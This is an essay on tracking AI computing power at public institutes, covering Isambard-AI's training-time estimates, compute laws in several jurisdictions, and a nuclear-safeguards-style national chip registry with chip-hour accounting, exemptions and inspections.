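Isambard-AI, which opened in July 2025, is the UK's most powerful supercomputer. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, it has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining a GPU of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor. The machine sits in what looks like four large shipping containers joined together and draws less than 5 megawatts, compared with about 300 for Colossus.

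The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds the machine, and the university's supercomputing centre runs it. The university's account does not name the legal owner. Researchers in universities and industry apply for time through a national programme, the AI Research Resource. A separate £500 million government fund, Sovereign AI, gives dedicated access to the companies it invests in.

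The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* says that thousands of people, including academics and staff of government bodies and small businesses, have used the national programme on hundreds of projects. Bristol can report the chips easily enough, but people who mostly work elsewhere decide what they are used for.

### How long a training run would take

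The number of chips matters because it determines how large a model an institute could train, and how quickly. The time is the total number of operations divided by the speed the cluster achieves:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they lose time waiting for data and for each other. If utilisation is 40 per cent, Isambard-AI achieves 5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 4.6 million seconds, or 53 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost a year and a half.

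The table repeats the calculation for three other public systems. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, uses the same kind of chip as Isambard-AI. For Solstice, the peak speed per chip comes from Epoch AI's figures for another planned Blackwell cluster. For Lux, the peak speed per chip is half the speed at 8-bit precision, which is the usual ratio.

| System | Chips | Peak speed per chip (16-bit FLOP per second) | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
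|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 53 days | 530 days |
| Lux | about 4,030 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 29 days | 290 days |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 12 days | 123 days |
| Solstice (planned) | 100,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 days | 13 days |

These times assume that one project has the whole machine and that nothing breaks. At 20 per cent utilisation they would double. Public machines have many users, and it would be hard to give one team all of Isambard-AI for 53 days without the others noticing. But with a tenth of the machine for a year, a project could do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 70 per cent of 10²⁵.

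Computing centres usually allocate time in node-hours. On Lux, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 350,000 node-hours, a tenth of the year's supply, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the entire year's supply. An administrator reading the allocation records would almost certainly notice either job, but the records would not necessarily show what had been trained.

Advertised speeds can distort the calculation. The University of Bristol gives Isambard-AI "over 21 exaflops of AI performance", nearly four times the 16-bit speed used here. One doubling comes from counting 8-bit operations, which the chips do twice as fast. The other probably comes from a hardware shortcut, seldom used in training, that skips zeros. Putting 21 exaflops into the formula would give 14 days for 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 53.

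Public institutes are not necessarily training such models. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that academic institutions produced about 65 per cent of large-scale machine-learning models in 2012 but only 10 per cent in 2023. However, a university now hosts a machine that could reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that appears in European law, in under two months.

### The American order that asked about clusters

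The United States briefly had the beginnings of a compute registry. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require companies, other organisations and individuals that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Universities fell within that wording, but the threshold would have exempted nearly all of them. Until the Commerce Department set its own figure, the reporting duty applied to clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second. Isambard-AI, had it been in the United States, would have reached about a fifth of that, even by its highest advertised figure. Lux would have reached two-fifths. Solstice would exceed the threshold, at about 2.2 × 10²⁰, but who would have had to report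 it is less clear, because contractors run both Argonne and Oak Ridge for the government.

The order also required companies, but no one else, to report the training of powerful models. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Isambard-AI could do 10²³ operations in about 13 hours. As the order was worded, a university that trained a biological model of that size did not have to report it, even though the government had set the lower threshold because it considered such models risky at a smaller scale.

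### Laws that apply to models

More recent laws mostly regulate the developer of a model rather than the owner of the cluster. If a start-up trains a model on Isambard-AI and sells it in Europe, the start-up has duties under European law, but hosting the machine does not give the University of Bristol those duties.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes furthest towards covering public bodies. Its definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, so state ownership alone does not exempt a national laboratory. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks.

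But two of the act's exclusions fit public institutes well. One covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body runs them. The other covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory could train a model well above 10²⁵ FLOP for its own research and have no obligations to the Commission. If it later released the model for general use, it could lose the exclusion.

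The institute itself is the first to judge whether its purpose is purely scientific. Similarly, the additional protocol's exception for "basic scientific research" allows a nuclear institute to decide that it need not declare an experiment.

California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Several of the richest private universities take in far more than that, but they remain below the compute threshold for now. Hardly any university could get exclusive use of a large enough cluster for long enough to cross it.

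The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, though the state later amended the act. The exemption is understandable, since lawmakers were worried about commercial developers and did not want to burden professors. But it depends on the type of institution and the declared purpose, so it would cover a training run of any size.

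China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. They do not apply to research institutions that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. The United Kingdom has no comparable law on frontier AI. Its government gets most of its information about Isambard-AI from paying for it and running the access programme.

A government can learn more about a cluster by funding it than it can from these laws. A ministry that pays for a cluster can demand to know how many chips arrived and who uses them. But other parts of the government don't automatically get that information, and a cluster that a university buys with donations or research income may have no single public funder.

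### What outsiders can already find out

Chip counts are often easier to establish for ordinary public machines than for those owned by companies. The State of AI Report treats its figures for national supercomputers as exact because the operators publish them, while many of its company figures are estimates or announced plans. Public institutes want researchers to use their machines, so they have to describe them.

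TechRadar's report on Lux shows that published descriptions can be detailed enough to estimate a system's chip count. Neither AMD nor the manufacturer, HPE, said how many chips Lux has. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's user page gave a minimum of 4,000 chips and the whole system's peak speed at 64-bit precision. Dividing that speed by AMD's published speed for one chip gives about 4,030 chips, and the laboratory's other figures imply the same number. An outsider can therefore test the claim without visiting the laboratory, although all the figures come from the laboratory and its supplier.

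Procurement notices can reveal a project before any chips arrive. Argonne posted its request about the 100,000-GPU centre on the US government's public contracting site, and Smith could report the centre's size and expected investment the next day. Such notices show what an institute intends to buy, but they are poor evidence of what it owns, because projects can be delayed, as Equinox was.

The best-known public record is the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives the top ten for November 2026, seven of which are at public institutions. The real split between public and private systems is almost the reverse. Entry is voluntary, and companies have little reason to interrupt profitable work to run the ranking's test or to tell competitors about their largest clusters.

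The test also measures the wrong thing for AI, because it uses 64-bit arithmetic. At that precision, Lux is about a sixth as fast as Frontier, an older machine at the same laboratory, but at 16-bit precision it is about 70 per cent as fast. The test can also overstate a machine's relative speed for AI. Pilz and colleagues compare Japan's public supercomputer Fugaku with Microsoft's Eagle, which scores only slightly higher in the ranking but is almost seven times faster at 8-bit precision.

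A voluntary list can also stop covering a whole country. Chinese owners stopped entering systems in 2022, according to Pilz and colleagues, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. Then in June 2026 LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place. The Vanguard USA reports that the organisers received no other large Chinese system for the November edition. China's public laboratories may well have other large systems, but readers cannot tell from the list.

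A government can disclose that a computer exists while keeping its use secret. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does classified work for the American nuclear-weapons programme, yet it ranks second in the TOP500 and its hardware specifications are public. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much computing it can do, but very little about what it is used for. An intelligence agency may have clusters it has never announced, which no estimate of the public share can include.

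Rented compute is also hard to see. Under the Solstice agreement, Oracle was to give the Energy Department immediate access to Oracle's own AI chips. Government scientists use those chips, but if the chips are counted anywhere, they are counted as Oracle's. Universities can rent GPUs too. Large rentals are expensive enough to show up in a university's accounts, but outsiders don't ordinarily see those accounts.

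## What the nuclear cases imply for accounting for public compute

A national registry could bring these scattered records together. At its simplest, it would list which institute holds which AI chips and where. A fuller version would also record the large jobs each cluster runs.

Researchers have compared this task with nuclear safeguards for several years. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed tracking AI chips from the factory and inspecting samples of them, citing the IAEA as a precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists similarities between the two fields, including secrets to protect and nationwide inventories of items with both civilian and military uses. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's tools one by one. Much of this work concerns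 governments that check companies or one another, while the four nuclear cases concern the narrower problem of a government that has to check its own laboratories.

### Chips bought before the registry opens

A registry that started with new purchases would be incomplete from its first day, as Egypt's 1982 inventory was. According to Shavit, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and governments might not even be able to locate many of them.

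New chips are easier to track. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the size used for efficient AI training. A group of governments could record each chip's serial number at the factory and its owner after sale, in what Shavit calls a chip-owner directory. Owners would report resales and damage, and inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips.

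For older chips, the registry needs a starting inventory in which every institute lists the AI chips it held on a particular day, including idle machines, machines on loan and servers that research groups bought with their own grants. The research groups' servers are the most likely to be missed, since the central computing office may not know about them. A university would probably keep finding forgotten servers, as Egypt kept finding unreported uranium, so the registry should accept late additions without penalty for a year or so. The inventory would take somebody in each department perhaps a few days, and registry staff could compare it with suppliers' sales records.

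This is probably the easiest of the five failures to repair, and it matters less as the chips age. Egypt had the same duty to report its uranium in 2004 as in 1982, but a ten-year-old chip is so much slower than a new one that few people will keep paying for the electricity to run it.

### Unrecorded work on a registered cluster

The AI equivalent of the undeclared work at Pitesti, Seoul and Inshas is an unreported training run on a cluster that the registry lists correctly. A list of chips can't reveal such a run, but the cluster's own records might. Shared clusters use a scheduler, software that assigns chips to jobs and logs who used them and for how long. An accountant can use that log to account for chip-hours much as a nuclear inspector accounts for kilograms of uranium.

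Take a university cluster of 2,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100, over a 30-day month:

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (2,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days) | 1,440,000 |
| Jobs in the scheduler log | 1,360,000 |
| Maintenance | 50,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |

The unexplained hours are about 2 per cent of the total, equal to 42 chips running all month. They may have dull causes, such as crashed jobs, tests by the staff or chips waiting for work. But suppose somebody used all of them for training. At 40 per cent of peak speed, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the total is:

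30,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP

That is 0.4 per cent of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and would be about 1 per cent even at peak speed. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need a gap like this every month for 19 years, so the balance is good enough to rule out a very large run.

The monthly gap is too large to rule out a research experiment. It is about a seventh of the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP that Shavit gives for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. Three months of such gaps would exceed the American order's threshold of 10²³ for biological models. The accountant should therefore add up the gaps from month to month instead of writing each one off.

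A mislabelled job leaves no gap in the accounts. Suppose 300,000 of the 1.36 million hours are logged as work on a climate model but were actually used to train a language model. The total would still be 1.36 million hours, yet the mislabelled work would come to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times what could be done in the unexplained hours. South Korea's chemical enrichment test was similar, because the uranium powder was in the accounts and only its use was missing.

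To catch a wrong label, somebody has to compare the declared work with the hours it took. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, give a formula for this:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a research group declares a training run of 10²³ operations. If the accountant assumes 50 per cent utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training, the run should have taken about 56,000 chip-hours. If the log shows 100,000 chip-hours, 44,000 of them are unexplained. But the run may have used all 100,000 because the group reached only 28 per cent utilisation, which would not be surprising for code written by a doctoral student. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90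 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming.

A strict check would therefore raise many false alarms at a university. Baker and colleagues suggest giving honest users technical help to reach the expected efficiency. That would cost the registry money, but the university would get faster software.

### Research exemptions

A compute registry would need exemptions, even though an institute could misuse them as KAERI did. Shavit would like to exempt some chips for education and small research projects, for which compliance would be too burdensome. AI chips also do other scientific computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit sees no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network. Until there is one, some chips must go unmonitored, and the monitoring can give no assurance about how they are used.

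The nuclear rules are a better pattern for exemptions than the AI laws' exclusions for research. As with nuclear material, each exemption would require a request. Exempt chips would stay on the list, each university would have a limit on how many it could exempt, and an exemption would lapse if its chips were linked to a larger cluster. Without the limit, twenty departments at one university could exempt 100 chips each, for a total of 2,000, as many as the whole cluster in the example.

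An exemption based on the number of chips would also be safer than one based on the purpose of the work, because an outsider can count chips, but the institute itself decides what to call scientific research.

### An institute that reports on itself

The people who run the machines would supply most entries in the registry. At a university, that would be the computing centre, whose director would answer to the same management as the researchers. South Korea had a similar arrangement when its nuclear-control experts worked at a centre attached to KAERI. At a government laboratory, the ministry that pays for the chips might also keep the registry, much as Romania's nuclear committee both funded and inspected research.

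A registry run by a science ministry could also lack authority over clusters that belong to the defence or health ministry, unless the law that creates the registry explicitly covers them. Egypt's nuclear accounting body had a similar gap in its authority.

The obvious remedy is an independent office whose staff are allowed to enter any listed site, read the logs and interview users. Recruiting for it would be hard, because most people who understand large clusters work for the institutes and companies that own them.

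An easier addition would be to give the computing centre its own legal duty to report. Baker and colleagues discuss how to decide whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. They suggest that a provider that fails to report a violation it should have noticed may be complicit. At a university, this duty would give the computing centre a reason to question a powerful professor. But it should cover only what the centre can see in its logs, since the centre often cannot tell what a job is doing.

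### Classified state work

Registry officials could be as powerless at a military or intelligence cluster as Taiwan's civilian council was at INER, although the secrecy may be lawful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. If armed forces consider their chips crucial, they will not want outsiders to know where all of them are.

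A registry could make an arrangement for classified chips, as the IAEA can for permitted military uses of nuclear material. A named minister could certify a single entry that gives the number of chips in classified use but not their location or purpose. Accountants could then compare the country's total supply of chips with its civilian and classified holdings. As Harack and colleagues point out, the more of a finite supply is accounted for, the less can be undeclared. Inspectors with security clearance could check the classified figure.

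Technology may eventually allow more than this. Harack and colleagues recommend research into movable data centres that inspectors could monitor without learning where they are. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. For now, a national registry is weakest at checking its own government. A purely national registry has no substitute for the informant who provided the decisive information in Taiwan or for the pressure from Washington.

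### How chips differ from nuclear material

The nuclear comparison works best for tracking who owns chips. Chips have serial numbers and come from a few factories, so a count of them can be exact. Uranium is harder to count because it sticks to equipment and gets lost in processing, and South Korea could not fully account for 17.5 kg of its uranium metal. Chips are also easier to track than the other things an AI developer needs. Baker and colleagues point out that data and algorithms take up little physical space and that electricity has many other uses.

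The nuclear comparison is much weaker for what people do with the chips. Computation leaves no residue like the particles that exposed KAERI's plutonium chemistry. Later jobs overwrite the chip's memory, and a log can disappear when a disk fails or a university replaces its scheduler. The lasting product is a trained model, a file that somebody can copy or delete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, whereas there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen.

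Sharing and renting make public compute harder to account for. Many users of a public machine work elsewhere, and a university can rent chips abroad, where they would appear in the other country's registry, if it has one. Before it was revoked, the American order included identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats these checks as a precedent for such rules.

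A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The explosive potential of a significant quantity of plutonium doesn't change, but better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given AI capability, and chips become faster and more numerous. Baker and colleagues therefore think that rules probably can't hold back any particular capability indefinitely. A registry would have to revise its thresholds regularly.

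But the biggest difference is that AI chips have many ordinary uses. Scientists use them every day to forecast weather or model molecules, and nearly all of this work is harmless. Few people have any reason to dissolve irradiated uranium, so a government can reasonably ask about every gram. Asking about every chip-hour would swamp the registry and hold up research for very little benefit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also judged in 2023 that states would probably be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, though this might change as the risks became more pressing.

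### Proposals for checking what chips do

Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations and adapted it to compute. In their scheme, a verifier has to establish four things:

- the declared jobs took place as described;
- those jobs complied with the rules;
- nobody made large undeclared use of a known cluster;
- there are no large undeclared clusters.

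Reconciling chip-hours helps mainly with the third. Baker and colleagues propose six broad methods for the whole task: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. The technical methods still need much research. The methods that rely on staff could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

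Computation leaves no lasting trace, but Shavit's design would create one. During training, the chip's built-in software would occasionally save part of the model's weights, the numbers it learns, and record a short digital fingerprint of them. The owner would keep records of the training, and an inspector could later check whether those records reproduce the fingerprint. Reliable methods for this check did not yet exist in 2023.

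The number of inspections needed to catch a run depends heavily on its size. Shavit calculates that for an owner with 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine chips 243 times a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching each run the size of GPT-3 within 30 days. By the same formula, inspectors would need to examine about 290 of the university's 2,000 chips every month to catch work the size of the 30,000-hour gap. Runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP are much easier to catch. Shavit estimates that roughly 230 inspectors could cover the whole world at that scale, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

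More recent proposals avoid changing the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record fingerprints and times for all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator could later show that the declared jobs match the recorded traffic. The method is not designed to find undeclared hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks declared work using the electric current a chip draws, with measurements from an NVIDIA H200.

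Power monitoring has limits even when everyone is honest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular modelling, which are typical jobs on a public cluster. When someone is deliberately hiding computing, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power monitoring alone limits it only weakly, though re-running the declared work helps.

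In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify one another's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Verification is easier for a national registry in one respect, because much of the proposed technology is meant to protect secrets from rival states. Baker and colleagues accept simpler methods for work that is not sensitive. A university can show an inspector its climate model's code, and would need the protective technology only for companies or classified projects that use its machines.

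### Remedies and their cost to research

Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 per cent overhead on training much more readily than 20 per cent. A public institute may struggle to afford even 1 per cent, but some of the remedies that the nuclear cases support best are cheap.

Universities could keep compute records for longer than South Korea had to keep its nuclear records. A scheduler log is small, so storing it for 20 years and depositing a copy with the registry would cost little. Training data and saved copies of models are harder to keep, because one copy can take up terabytes and the data may include medical records. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data for perhaps only days, storing samples, or leaving the data with its owners. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the scheduler log for decades and the bulky or private material only briefly, unless the registry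 has an open question about it.

Reporting by type of work takes more work than reporting by quantity because somebody has to define the types. However, a rule based on quantity alone would not have covered KAERI's enriched uranium, and AI thresholds have a similar weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a proxy because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to apply a better test. A registry could add a short list of sensitive subjects, such as models trained mainly on biological sequences, to the form researchers already use to request computer time. If the list is too broad, it will cover ordinary protein research, and scientists will tick boxes without thinking.

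Reading published papers exposed Egypt's experiments, and it should work for some AI research too. If a paper reports a training run on 256 chips for three weeks, registry staff can look for about 129,000 chip-hours in the university's records. This adds almost no work for the researchers. But if the registry punishes every discrepancy, researchers may stop publishing how much computing they used, which would harm science and oversight. The registry should therefore respond to a first mismatch by asking for a correction.

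Protected reporting by staff would also be fairly cheap. Baker and colleagues point out that administrators and purchasing staff may know about a hidden cluster, and that people who manage a known cluster may notice undeclared use. They suggest that relevant employees make routine private visits to the verifier, so that a whistleblower doesn't stand out. At a university, the reporting channel should bypass the department, because a doctoral student depends on the supervisor for a degree and references. False accusations are a risk, particularly in a small group where everybody can guess who complained.

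I would not rely heavily on staff to expose small experiments, though.

Large AI projects can involve hundreds of employees who could become whistleblowers, but a research experiment may need only a few people. No public account of KAERI's laser work, which involved about 14 scientists, mentions a whistleblower. Harack and colleagues consider whistleblower schemes quick to set up but not reliable enough for an agreement to depend on them alone.

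Outside access takes the most time and goodwill. South Korea refused two visits to its laser centre when it had no clear duty to allow them, so the law should say who may visit a cluster and how soon the institute must let them in. Most discrepancies should never lead to a visit. Baker and colleagues propose requesting clarification first, then conducting a focused investigation, and stopping the machines only in extreme cases. For the university in the example, a one-day shutdown would lose 48,000 chip-hours, more than the month's unexplained gap.

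### The case for leaving small academic clusters out

A cluster of 100 H100-class chips at 40 per cent utilisation would need about eight years to do 10²⁵ FLOP. Its owners may have one part-time administrator, or a student who looks after the machines between experiments. Monthly reconciliation would take up that person's time, and the government would learn almost nothing from it about very large models.

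Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their proposals. To cover it, verifiers would need more precise methods and more intrusive access to weaker clusters and even consumer hardware. They acknowledge that small-scale uses can also be dangerous, but think the limit could protect against government overreach. Harack and colleagues say that exempting less powerful hardware would leave a significant share of AI work unregulated, at least at first, but would make an agreement much easier to implement.

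There are two good objections. The same 100 chips could do 10²³ FLOP in about a month, enough to reach the American order's threshold for biological models. Developers may also learn to train large models across many small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume in order to test their proposals under difficult conditions. The nuclear cases seem to support these objections because they involved tiny amounts of material.

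But the IAEA could care about milligrams because so few laboratories separate plutonium or enrich uranium. Small AI clusters are common, and if a registry required detailed reports from all of them, its staff would have less time for the large machines. It makes more sense to exempt small clusters from routine reports on use, while still applying the short list of sensitive subjects to everyone. Each university would still report the total number of chips in its exempt clusters once a year, so that the registry's staff could notice if many small clusters added up to a large one.
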